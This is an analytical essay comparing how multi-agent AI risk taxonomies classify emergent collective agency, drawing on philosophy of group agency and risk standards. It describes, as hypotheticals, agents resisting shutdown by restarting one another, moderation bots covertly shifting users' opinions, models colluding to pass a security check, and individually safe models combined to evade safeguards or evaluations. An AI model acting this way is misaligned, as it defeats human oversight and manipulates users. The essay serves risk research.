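# Emergent agency as a risk factor in taxonomies of multi-agent AI risk

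## What do taxonomies mean by a risk factor, a failure mode and a collective agent?

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents, where one agent's actions can depend on another's. Researchers often sort the risks of such systems into taxonomies, which list the ways interacting agents can go wrong and the conditions that make this more likely. Several taxonomies include an entry for a group that comes to behave like an agent itself, with goals or abilities that none of its members has.

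Taxonomies differ on whether emergent agency is a risk factor or a failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the term "emergent agency" and lists it as one of seven risk factors. Others include network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections that greatly change the group's behaviour) and selection pressures (features of training or adoption that favour some kinds of behaviour over others). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, instead lists a population of agents acquiring collective capabilities as one of the failures.

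### An example

Hammond and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social networking site. Each bot has a routine job, with some trying to raise user engagement and others filtering out unwanted content, but together they subtly and systematically shift users' political views.

Suppose each bot in the sketch adjusts to whatever the other bots leave on the page, and the site's engineers tested the bots individually but never together. After some months, the feed leans heavily to one political side, and the users' opinions have drifted with it. The unmonitored mutual adjustment is a condition that made trouble likely. The tilted feed is the failure, because the site's owner did not want it. The harm is to the users, whose opinions have been manipulated without their knowledge. The group of bots is the system an inspector would identify as risky, and is distinct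 from the condition, the failure and the harm.

So far this is easy. It gets harder if the inspector reports that the bots, taken together, are *trying* to move public opinion.

### Agents, systems of agents and emergence

Reid and colleagues count a system as an AI agent only if it combines a large language model with software that lets it run in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. Hammond and colleagues use the term more loosely. They tend to reserve it for systems that are more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed, but concede that the line between an "agent" and a mere "system" is not always clear.

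Several agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what each other does or knows. The link may be a formal call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents because each has its own context. Ten copies of a moderation bot on ten unconnected websites do not form a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in 2026 and found that few had connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools in which one agent hands out sub-tasks to others. But agents can also become connected by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. Moderation bots that share a feed are linked in this unplanned way.

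Emergence, in the sense that matters for these taxonomies, is the appearance of a property in the whole that no part has alone. Hammond and colleagues separate it from mere accumulation. If ten bots delete ten times as many posts as one bot, nothing has emerged. (Researchers also call an ability "emergent" when large models have it and smaller ones do not. That is a different idea, about the size of one model and not about the number of agents.)

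A group can reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three bots decide whether to remove a post, under a rule that a post must be removed if it is false, harmful and spreading fast. The first bot classifies the post as false and harmful but not spreading fast, the second as false and spreading fast but not harmful, and the third as harmful and spreading fast but not false. They vote on each test separately. Every test passes by two votes to one, so the group removes the post, although each bot on its own would have left it up. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) draws on formal results about this kind of aggregation, in which the members' attitudes together determine the group's attitudes, yet in extreme cases no member shares the group's attitude on a given issue.

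Anyone can work out the verdict from the votes and the rule. The verdict is emergent, but that is little reason to call the three bots an agent, because emergence is easy to produce and agency requires more.

### When is a group an agent?

Hammond and colleagues take their test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ascribes goals and intentions to a thing when, and only when, doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In a phrase that List quotes, Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires. This works well for people and complex animals, but physics is a better way to predict what a volcano will do.

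The same test applies to groups. A collective agent, in this predictive sense, is a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating the group itself as pursuing goals. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony. It would be odd to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but that goal may predict very well what the colony does.

An inspector of the moderation bots would want to know whether assuming that "the group is trying to move opinion" helps predict what the bots do. Suppose the engineers change the ranking rule that seemed to cause the tilt. If the tilt disappears, a goal adds little to an explanation based on the bad ranking rule. If the tilt returns through deletions, and then by another route after the next repair, there is some reason to include a goal in the explanation.

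Some philosophers want more than this. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, their book of 2011, argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents over and above the people who compose them. Building on that book, List sets three conditions that any intentional agent has to meet, whether it is a person, a robot or a firm:

- Some of its internal states represent the world around it, and these play the part of beliefs.
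- Other states motivate it towards one outcome and away from another, and these play the part of desires or goals.
- It can interact with its environment on the basis of both, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of a man who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. He holds that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and he treats consciousness as a separate matter. His conditions are stricter than Dennett's test in one respect. For Dennett, being an agent just means being successfully interpretable as one, whereas List treats successful interpretation as good but fallible evidence that the three conditions hold. A group of bots might look purposeful for a while without having anything at the group level that functions as a belief or a goal.

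List also excludes many groups, including some whose members act together. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because calling them one would not help explain anything. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are not group agents either. They coordinate, and may even share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals. This distinction matters for AI because coordination is easier to find than group agency. Two trading bots that settle on a high price are cooperating when they ought to compete, but this does not show that the pair is an agent.

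The two standards are probably closer in practice than the philosophy suggests. List's argument for group agents starts from the fact that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of firms and states without ascribing goals to them, which gives a provisional reason to think that the goals are real. A follower of List and a follower of Dennett would therefore look for much the same evidence, but the follower of List would require more of it. Hammond and colleagues ask only that ascribing a goal be useful, whereas List's argument applies only if it is indispensable. If ascribing a goal to a group of bots is a convenient way to predict its behaviour, but describing each bot separately would explain that behaviour just as well, the group meets Hammond and colleagues' standard and gets no support from List's. Since Hammond and colleagues chose the predictive standard, it is fair to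 judge their list by it.

### From risk factor to harm

The vocabulary of risk is difficult mostly because some authors use the same words more strictly than others. Reid and colleagues describe risk as a causal chain that starts with a risk factor, a condition in how the agents are deployed that makes a failure more likely. The mechanism is the process by which that condition causes the failure, the failure mode is the specific way the system fails, and the consequence is the harm that follows. In the case of the bots, the risk factor is that they adjust to one another and nobody tests this adjustment. The mechanism is the feedback by which each bot's choices change the material the others work on. The failure mode is the tilted feed, and the consequence is the resulting harm to users.

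A single risk factor can contribute to several failures, and a failure can result from several factors. Reid and colleagues insist that a risk factor is not itself a failure, since an organisation can have the factor and still deploy successfully.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish risk factors from failure modes less sharply. They name three failure modes: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. Risk factors are the ways these failures can arise, largely independently of the agents' exact goals, and the list of factors is "not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Hammond and colleagues also put failures that stem from agents' incompetence or vulnerability under the risk factors rather than the failure modes, so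 a risk factor in their scheme can include failures. They might need this flexibility for cases like the tilted feed, which none of the three failure modes describes well.

### Must everything in a list of risks be of one kind?

The international standards on risk are older and much more general than this literature, so they are a reasonable place to look for a rule about what such a list may include. The broadest is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". It does not restrict what an element may be. An earlier ISO vocabulary, from 2009, included a note that a risk source "can be tangible or intangible" (reproduced in the drilling industry's glossary, IADC Lexicon's *Risk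 source*). A risk source could therefore be a thing, such as a group of bots, or a condition, such as the rule by which they rank posts.

ISO defines an event as an occurrence or a change in a particular set of circumstances, and a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects objectives. A note adds that an event can itself be a risk source. The tilt in the feed could therefore be classed both as a result of the bots' interaction and as a source of something worse, such as a disputed election.

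Product safety engineers use a narrower set of terms, defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a change in political opinion alone would not count, although it could be a consequence under ISO 31000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), adopts the same definitions of hazard, hazardous event and risk. It notes that safety assurance traditionally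 deals with physical and environmental harm and has only recently begun to cover some psychological harm.

Even this stricter tradition lists different kinds of things as hazards. ISO/IEC defines hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events separately, then tells assessors to identify each hazard "including reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events". The electrotechnical vocabulary in Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) lets a hazard be named after its origin or the expected harm, with examples such as "toxic hazard" and "drowning hazard". An oil and gas producers' definition, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Hazard*, covers "an object, physical effect or condition". This mixing has carried over to AI. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), threats can lead to hazards or be a type of hazard. The paper's example of a hazard is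 a language model that produces biased text, which Reid and colleagues would more likely classify as a failure.

Mixing different kinds of things in a list of hazards can confuse readers. The standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, gives examples of hazards that range from chemicals and electrical energy to incorrect information in a manual. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, reports that the last example often confuses people, because wrong information injures nobody directly and is only a step in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. Many companies therefore adopt a narrower definition of their own, which the standards allow but do not require. So emergent agency is not out of place in a list of risk factors merely because it is a different kind of thing from the other entries.

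It is still unclear whether a collective agent is the thing whose risk analysts rate or one of their reasons for rating that thing as they do. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, an assessor starts from a product or system, works out who will use it and for what, and then lists the hazards that arise in its use. The assessor rates the product, and the hazards raise or lower its rating. With the moderation bots, the thing being rated is presumably the group, and a collective agent, if there is one, is that same group described differently.

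## What does the Cooperative AI Foundation's report count as emergent agency?

Hammond and colleagues count as emergent agency any goals or capabilities that a group of AI systems has but none of its members has. Their one-line definition requires only one of the two. This makes the category wider than its name suggests, because a group may be able to do something that no member can do and still have no goal of its own.

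### Three failures and seven ways to reach them

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination requires identical objectives, like those of teammates who win or lose together. Two agents that each want to win the same prize have different objectives. If the objectives only partly overlap, the failure is conflict, which covers any outcome where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off, such as an overfished lake or a war. Hammond and colleagues list no failure of cooperation for completely opposed objectives, since one agent can gain only what another loses.

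The risk factors are the "mechanisms" behind these failures, and one factor can lead to several of them. Private information, for example, can make teammates miscoordinate and can make rivals fight. The seven factors are:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections greatly changes what the whole group does.
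- Selection pressures: the ways in which people train agents, and choose which ones to keep, favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create dangerous feedback loops and become hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on mutual gains, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
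- Emergent agency: systems that are harmless on their own combine into something with different goals or capabilities.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents make new kinds of attack possible and give attackers new targets.

Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how risk factors can lead to a failure. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. The two copies then chose actions for cars on a simulated two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up behind. The cars blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 when copies without the fine-tuning chose the actions. The cars had the same objective, so the failure is miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues attribute it to information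 asymmetries and selection pressures, presumably because neither model knew the other's convention and because training had given each a different one. Both conditions existed before the emergency vehicle arrived and would have done no harm on an empty road.

Emergent agency fits this pattern less well. "Information asymmetry" names a starting condition that may lead to trouble, whereas "emergent agency" names something that results from combining harmless systems. Other entries in the list also refer to products of interaction. Feedback loops result from agents adapting to one another, and many of the new security weaknesses result from the agents' number and connections. Excluding emergent agency because it is a product of interaction would therefore mean excluding destabilising dynamics too, and probably multi-agent security. A product of interaction can still be a risk factor because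 it can cause further effects. For example, a feedback loop among trading programs results from their rules and may then cause a crash.

### From "emergent behavior" to emergent agency

Lewis Hammond presented the first public version of the taxonomy in a talk in December 2023, fourteen months before Hammond and colleagues published it. It already had the three failure modes and described risk factors as mechanisms that lead to them. Of its eight risk factors, six had the same names as now, or nearly the same. The seventh, "issues with training data", has no entry of its own in the published list, although bad habits that agents pick up from human data appear there under selection pressures. The eighth, now called emergent agency, was "emergent behavior that happens when you have large populations of agents".

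The new name made the category narrower. Hammond and colleagues concede that, in a sense, everything they study emerges from multi-agent systems. A price war, for example, emerges from the interaction of sellers. A category called "emergent behaviour" could therefore include the other six. They restrict the category to what emerges at the level of the collective, and exclude cases in which an individual agent learns something new because other agents are present. Other researchers have used "emergent" for such cases, in which individual agents learned to use tools, move about or communicate. Hammond and colleagues place this behaviour under selection pressures because pressure from other agents drives it.

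This rule treats two similar cases differently. Hammond and colleagues classify a change that interaction produces in an individual agent by its cause, but they classify a new trait that interaction gives the group by the trait itself. The second practice is why the list can be criticized for mixing causes with effects. There may be a good practical reason for it, though. Hammond and colleagues describe the current understanding of how and when collective goals and capabilities emerge as "rudimentary at best", and it is hard to classify something by a cause that nobody has identified. Selection pressure on individual agents is much better understood, because developers apply it every time they train a model.

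The overlap is unlikely to be accidental, because two researchers at Charles University worked on both sections. Jan Kulveit led the section on emergent agency, Tomáš Gavenčiak led the one on network effects, and each contributed to the other's section. They still put collective agents and the networks in which such agents might appear under separate headings.

### Capabilities that no member has

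Hammond and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to emerge when a combination of systems overcomes the limits that made each one safe. A system may be safe because it works in only one narrow field, or because it has no long-term memory and cannot plan far ahead. In their main example, one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises new chemicals. Together they could form an automated workflow that designs and tests compounds until it produces a dangerous one, which none of the three could come close to doing alone.

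They compare this with the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions without looking ahead, and the critic only evaluates those actions, yet the pair can learn to plan for the long term. The comparison is good evidence that a combination can have an ability that neither part has. It is weaker evidence that this will happen when nobody intends it, because engineers combine actors and critics precisely to get long-term planning.

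The argument matters most for people who hope to make AI safe by keeping it narrow. In 2019, the researcher Eric Drexler described a future in which many specialised "AI services" do the work that might otherwise fall to one general-purpose agent. This appeals partly because narrow tools seem inherently less dangerous. If narrow tools can combine into a general, autonomous system, showing that each tool is safe does little to show that the whole system is. Hammond and colleagues add, more speculatively, that a collection of agents might automate AI research and so improve itself repeatedly, even though no single member could.

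None of this requires a collective agent, meaning a group with goals of its own. If a chemist asks the workflow for a compound with certain properties, an observer might well predict the workflow's behaviour by treating it as trying to find that compound. But the goal came from the chemist, and only the ability to reach it emerged from the combination. If the workflow made a nerve agent because a criminal asked for one, the danger would come from what the group can do for its user, and we could describe that danger completely without mentioning agency.

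### Goals that no member has

A termite colony illustrates both emergent capabilities and emergent goals. Mound-building is an emergent capability because no termite can do it alone. It is also an emergent goal because treating it as a goal helps predict the behavior of the colony but not of a single termite. Hammond and colleagues stress that goals are independent of abilities, so an observer could in principle ascribe a goal to a group that is bad at achieving it. For example, a colony that kept starting mounds but never finished one might still be easiest to understand as trying to build them.

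The report's AI example is a set of moderation bots that together shift the political views of a site's users. It presents this as a case where a combination of tools "may act as a (seemingly) goal-directed collective", and the qualifier "seemingly" is appropriate. The example describes the bots' individual tasks and their joint effect, but not how the tasks lead to the effect or what the bots would do if someone tried to stop them. A bad ranking rule might explain the effect just as well as a collective goal. The example therefore shows what an emergent goal would look like from outside, but gives little reason to expect one.

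They also list goals that more advanced groups might acquire, including gaining power, preserving themselves and competing with other groups. These goals could help the collective achieve some other end, even when they are of no use to an individual member. They explain self-preservation most fully. Agents working on a shared task might come to rely on one another, so that the task fails if the group breaks up. Self-preservation could then become a sub-goal of the whole group. Imagine one agent that writes software, one that tests it and one that repairs it. None of them does anything to protect itself, but each restarts the others when they stop, because it needs their output. An administrator who tried to switch them off one at a time would therefore have trouble stopping the group.

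Hammond and colleagues say that a group's objectives "supervene" on those of its members. In philosophy, one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. For example, the ranking of teams in a football league supervenes on the match results, since two seasons with the same results and rules must end with the same ranking. The dependence runs only one way, because many different sets of results can produce the same ranking. No single match has a ranking, even though the ranking depends entirely on the matches. Similarly, the term lets Hammond and colleagues attribute goals to a group without adding anything mysterious to its members.

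Taken literally, however, the claim is too strong. If a group's objectives supervene on its members' objectives alone, two groups whose members want the same things must have the same group objective, however the members are connected. That is hard to reconcile with the entry on network effects, which says that a small change in connections can transform the behaviour of the whole group. On the predictive test that Hammond and colleagues use, such a change could also alter the group's goal, even if every member's objectives stayed the same. The same moderation bots might push opinion to the left when they share one feed, but in no particular direction when each has its own.

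On a more generous reading, the group's goals depend on both the members' objectives and how the members interact, much as the league ranking depends on both the results and the rule for awarding points. This reading also fits better with the claim that risk factors are largely independent of incentives. If the members' objectives alone determined the group's goals, emergent goals would depend on incentives more than any other factor in the list does. But on the generous reading, the group's goals depend partly on the connections between agents, which are the subject of network effects. Emergent agency and network effects would therefore overlap even if researchers understood both perfectly.

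### Does agency need both goals and capabilities?

Hammond and colleagues are inconsistent about how goals and capabilities add up to agency. In their overview, emergent agency means that different "goals or capabilities" can emerge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report* (2025), also uses "or", but omits the overview's condition that the parts be innocuous. In the section on emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues divide the risks into dangerous capabilities and dangerous goals "and thus" arrive at the possibility of higher-level agency or collective intelligence, provided that intelligence consists in being able to solve problems and achieve goals. Here goals and capabilities seem to produce agency together.

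A workflow that can design poisons for whoever controls it would count as emergent agency if the definition uses "or", but probably not if it uses "and". The broader "or" version usefully covers such a workflow, which is worrying whether or not it is called an agent. But under that version, finding an emergent capability proves nothing about collective agents, although the category's name suggests that it does.

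The word "dangerous" also makes it harder to treat emergent goals as a risk factor. Private information, an ordinary risk factor, is not dangerous in itself, and agents who have it trade every day without harm. A dangerous goal, however, is already close to a failure. If a group of bots really is trying to manipulate voters, the site's owner can conclude that the system has gone wrong before anything else happens. Emergent capabilities are more like ordinary risk factors, since a group can have a dangerous ability for years and never use it.

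### The missing case study

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues note that the section on emergent agency is the only one without a case study. They knew of machines with emergent collective abilities and goals, such as a swarm of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. But they knew of no example of collective agency that involved advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models, or that posed an obvious risk. They called the discussion "necessarily quite speculative" because emergent phenomena in systems of advanced agents are hard to identify, in theory and in practice. In their conclusion, they said emergent agency was still hard to test with the systems of early 2025, even in toy settings.

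However, a table elsewhere in the same work, which ticks the failure modes and risk factors that each of the thirteen case studies represents, ticks emergent agency for two of them. These are the case study on the German retail petrol market and Case Study 12, "Overcoming Safeguards via Multiple Safe Models". The table does not strictly contradict the footnote, because both case studies appear in other sections, under collusion and multi-agent security. But the footnote also gives a reason for the gap, and that reason is hard to reconcile with the ticks.

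From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices in response to competitors, the weather and past sales. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2020), who found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in markets without a monopoly. Drivers paid for this, so the risk was clear. If the petrol market's tick means that the algorithms formed a collective agent, the footnote is wrong that there was no known example of a risky one. The tick more likely means something weaker. The case study attributes the higher prices to algorithms that adapted their strategies to collude. Each station could profit from high prices individually, and the case study describes no goal that belonged to the market as a whole but to none of the stations.

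Case Study 12 is about people combining AI models that seem safe individually to get harmful work done. It is unclear whether the case counts as emergent agency, because Hammond and colleagues write that emergent behaviours are "distinct from mere accumulations (as in Case Study 12, for example)". The bracket could mean that the case is a mere accumulation, which would put it outside the category, or that it illustrates the distinction and so is more than an accumulation. The tick in the table supports the second reading, as does their later discussion of safety, where they call the combination of individually safe models the simplest example of agents with collective goals or capabilities that no individual has.

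The second reading is probably right, in which case the example belongs in the category as an emergent capability. It isn't evidence of an emergent goal, because a person chooses the aim and divides up the work. This reading may also reconcile the footnote with the table, since the footnote is about collective *agency*, while the ticks seem to cover anything that a combination can do and its parts cannot. If so, the thirteen case studies include two examples of emergent capabilities and none of emergent goals, the stronger form of emergent agency.

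Five of the thirteen case studies in the table have ticks for risk factors but none for any failure mode, which affects how much weight to put on the distinction between the two. These include Case Study 12 and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. The crash was clearly a failure, but it wasn't miscoordination, conflict or collusion as Hammond and colleagues define them, so the scheme can describe it only by its risk factors. The lack of a failure mode for a group with a goal of its own is therefore part of a wider gap in the scheme.

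### Cause, result and implication

Hammond and colleagues define risk factors as routes to failure, but they also suggest that collusion, a failure mode, can produce emergent agency, a risk factor. They warn that collusion between AI systems could lead to "qualitatively new capabilities or goals", and they refer the reader to the section on emergent agency. Two agents might begin by sharing information that their owners wanted them to keep apart, acquire a joint ability to get past a security check, and then use that ability to collude on a larger scale. Because emergent agency can come both before and after collusion, nobody can tell from its position in a chain of events whether it is a factor or a failure. One overview table lists the three failure modes and the seven risk factors under the single heading "Risk".

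Emergent agency comes up again when Hammond and colleagues discuss what multi-agent risks imply for AI safety research. "Dangerous collective goals and capabilities" is one of the five implications they list. Emergent agency can consistently be both a risk factor and an implication, because the implication is mostly about research practice. Collusion and multi-agent security also reappear among the five. Developers have tested for dangerous capabilities one model at a time, and Hammond and colleagues argue that tests must start to take account of other agents. For instance, different models might each carry out a separate step of a cyberattack, and an evaluator who examined each model alone could approve all of them.

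## Where do other taxonomies put collective agency?

Later taxonomies differ on where to put a group that behaves like an agent. Reid and colleagues count it as a failure. Other taxonomies have no separate entry for it. Depending on the taxonomy, the closest equivalent is a broad category of multi-agent risks, a way those risks appear, or a measure that predicts instability.

### A failure of open environments

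Reid and colleagues wrote partly for organisations that deploy agents, so they sort risks by who governs the agents. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations let their agents interact under shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In "open environments", agents deal with strangers on the internet and no central authority sets the rules. Each tier has its own risk factors and failure modes, and those of earlier tiers still apply in later ones.

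Reid and colleagues list "emergent collective agency" as a failure mode of open environments. It occurs when a population of agents shows new collective capabilities or goals that no single agent has. Hammond and colleagues define emergent agency in almost the same way, and both definitions count a new capability even without a new goal. But Reid and colleagues' glossary defines agency as the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, so a population with a new capability but no goal would fit their definition of emergent collective agency without fitting their definition of agency.

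Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make this failure a particular concern in open environments. One is "substrate responsiveness". The substrate is the medium through which agents interact, such as a network, a marketplace or a shared file system, and it is responsive if the agents' actions change it. For example, agents may write tools that other agents find in a public registry and use. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to AI agents, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A responsive substrate lets agents influence each other without exchanging messages, much as termites coordinate by responding to what others have already built.

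Another condition is "persistent agent presence", which means that agents stay in place for a long time instead of stopping after one task, so they can accumulate resources and information. This probably matters for collective agency because a group can hardly pursue a goal for months if its members disappear after an hour, unless the substrate preserves the goal for their successors.

The remaining condition is "emergent-norm formation". Agents that coordinate informally may develop habits. These habits become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and they can outlast the agents that started them.

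AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, meets all three conditions on a small scale. It has run for over a year, and its agents have persistent memory. Their task was to interact with agents outside the Village, so they built a public repository where those agents could contact them, and revised its conventions when the contacts had problems. This coordination is impressive but gives little reason to ascribe a goal to the group, since people set the task.

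Reid and colleagues are not quite consistent about norms. They name all three conditions in their discussion of emergent collective agency, but in their table of risk factors they link norm formation only to collusion and to "substrate capture", in which some agents gain lasting influence over the systems that all of them use. The omission may be a slip, but it is hard to tell whether norm formation is a cause of collective agency or part of it. As evidence on collective agency, Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Ashery and colleagues saw populations of language models form shared conventions spontaneously. If a shared convention is a sign of collective agency, then norm formation is part of the failure rather than a cause of it. If norm formation is only a cause, the study is evidence of a risk factor, which by Reid and colleagues' own rule is not a failure.

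### When is a new collective ability a failure?

The definition of emergent collective agency does not require anything to have gone wrong, so it can count a success as a failure. For example, three coding agents might together write a program that pleases their owner and that none of them could write alone. This meets the definition because the group has a capability that no member has.

Reid and colleagues word this better in their introduction, where they worry about populations that acquire collective capabilities that no individual agent has "and no Principal sanctioned". A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The condition that no principal sanctioned the capability explains why collective agency might be a failure in itself. If a group can do something nobody authorised, people have lost some control over it, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

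The condition is easy to apply when one company owns all the agents, because the company can decide what it wants them to do. It is harder to apply in an open environment, where Reid and colleagues place the failure. Ten thousand agents may have thousands of principals, none of whom can approve anything on behalf of the rest. Nearly everything such a population does collectively is unsanctioned, including harmless things like settling on a common date format. A workable definition would probably have to require that the new capability or goal conflicts with what the principals want, or that the principals could not stop the population from acting on it.

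### Other factors that became failures

Reid and colleagues moved other risk factors besides emergent agency. "Destabilising dynamics", a risk factor for Hammond and colleagues, became a failure mode, as did many of the security problems, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. Information asymmetries remain a risk factor, and so do selection pressures, now called "adaptation pressures", under which repeated interaction favours agents that extract more value, whether or not their principals approve.

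Hammond and colleagues' entry on destabilising dynamics covers both the agents' mutual adaptation and the resulting instability, while Reid and colleagues separate them. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few sellers and many consumers' shopping agents. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it. The seller then raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so they all move to the next seller, which does the same. The failure is the disruption caused by the agents acting in unison. Its risk factors are that many agents respond alike to the same signal, that they affect one another through a shared environment, and that competition rewards this behaviour.

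The Australian scheme is fairly consistent. It does not single out collective agency, since it moves several other products of interaction out of the risk factors too.

The drawback of this consistency is that Reid and colleagues' causal chain has no step for one failure leading to another, which happens in their own examples. They describe collusion through substrate capture, as when colluding agents shape the reputation scores that newcomers rely on, and collusion through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Substrate capture and Sybil attacks are failure modes that here make another failure mode possible, as a risk factor does, but under Reid and colleagues' definition they cannot count as risk factors. The same problem arises with emergent collective agency. If a population acquires a goal and then colludes to achieve it, the goal made the collusion more likely. Hammond and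 colleagues can call such agency a risk factor without contradicting themselves.

### Does "emergent multi-agent behaviour" bring the ambiguity back?

Reid and colleagues also list a kind of emergence among the risk factors. They define "emergent multi-agent behaviour" as behaviours that arise from interaction and that no agent exhibits in isolation. This looks very much like the failure mode of emergent collective agency. A population that uses a new collective capability is doing something that no member does alone, so every visible case of the failure mode is also a case of the risk factor. Read literally, the definitions class the same conduct both as a failure and as something that only raises the risk of one.

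Reid and colleagues distinguish failures in how agents interact from failures in how organisations govern them, and they connect emergent multi-agent behaviour only to failures of evaluation. For example, a company may test each agent alone, find nothing wrong and deploy a system that behaves badly as a whole. In this case, the tests failed because of the emergent behaviour, whereas in emergent collective agency the population of agents has failed. The two classifications can reasonably be treated as compatible, because one event can be both a failure of the agents and a reason why somebody's tests missed it.

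One company owns the moderation bots, so they come under singular governance. The engineers tested the bots only one at a time, which Reid and colleagues would call an evaluation gap, with emergent multi-agent behaviour as its risk factor. The tilted feed might count as "shared-understanding drift", a failure in which agents keep adapting to one another until the group has moved away from its task. But if an inspector concluded that the bots were collectively *trying* to change public opinion, the company would find no entry for this under singular governance. It would have to use one from the tier for open environments, even though its agents never deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues describe their lists as selective, so this is an omission and not a contradiction. Still, their tiers separate emergent collective agency from the kind of case that Hammond and colleagues used to illustrate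 it.

Emergent multi-agent behaviour is an odd risk factor even on the generous reading. An organisation can tell from the design whether its agents exchange free-form text or share the same underlying model, two other risk factors in the list, but it usually has to run the system to find out whether new behaviour emerges. Reid and colleagues do write that the factor applies whenever agents interact over multiple rounds, particularly if they adapt to each other's outputs, and an organisation can check that in advance. "Repeated interaction between adaptive agents" would have been a better name, and would remove most of the ambiguity that the current name brings back.

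### The MIT repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. Its Domain Taxonomy has 24 subdomains for types of hazard and harm, and its Causal Taxonomy records who or what caused each risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose.

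Subdomain 7.6 covers multi-agent risks. Its definition attributes some of these to the agents' incentives, which may lead to conflict or collusion, and the rest to the system's structure. The structure can leave agents short of trust and common knowledge, open new ways to attack them, put them under selection pressures, and let one failure cascade into others. Most of Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors are recognisable here, some in other words, but emergent agency is the clear exception. The definition also lists selection pressures alongside cascading failures as products of the structure, so it does not separate conditions from failures.

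A collective agent could still fit elsewhere in the Domain Taxonomy. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals, and 7.2 covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Neither definition excludes a system made up of several agents, so an emergent goal could fall under 7.1 and an emergent capability under 7.2. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain, so presumably both could also fall under 7.6.

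The Causal Taxonomy has no option for a risk caused by an interaction among AI systems alone. The cause may be a human, an AI system, or "other", which means an interaction between humans and AI or an unclear cause. An assessor who believed that the moderation bots formed an agent could list an AI system as the cause of the tilted feed, while one who saw only a crowd of bots with no common purpose might choose "other". Intent raises the same problem. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the change in users' opinions might be intentional for the group and unintentional for every bot in it. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the group is an agent before classifying the cause.

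Only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed included multi-agent risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since used the same definition of the subdomain in a survey of 272 experts. One comment in it suggests that multi-agent risks could be a key mechanism behind another subdomain, the loss of human agency and autonomy, because people will lose track of millions of agents that produce patterns nobody foresaw. The comment is one person's suspicion, but it treats one category of risk as a cause of another, which shows that people who use such a list do not always keep causes and harms separate.

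### Small groups, large groups and a horizon

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2025) sorts risks mainly by the size of the group in which they appear. Micro-level risks arise between two and five agents, as when the agents slowly come to understand a key term differently. Meso-level risks arise among dozens or hundreds of agents. For instance, agents with the same biases may agree on a wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Macro-level risks affect the whole system. They include Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), polarisation, and the decline in quality when AI output is reused as training data.

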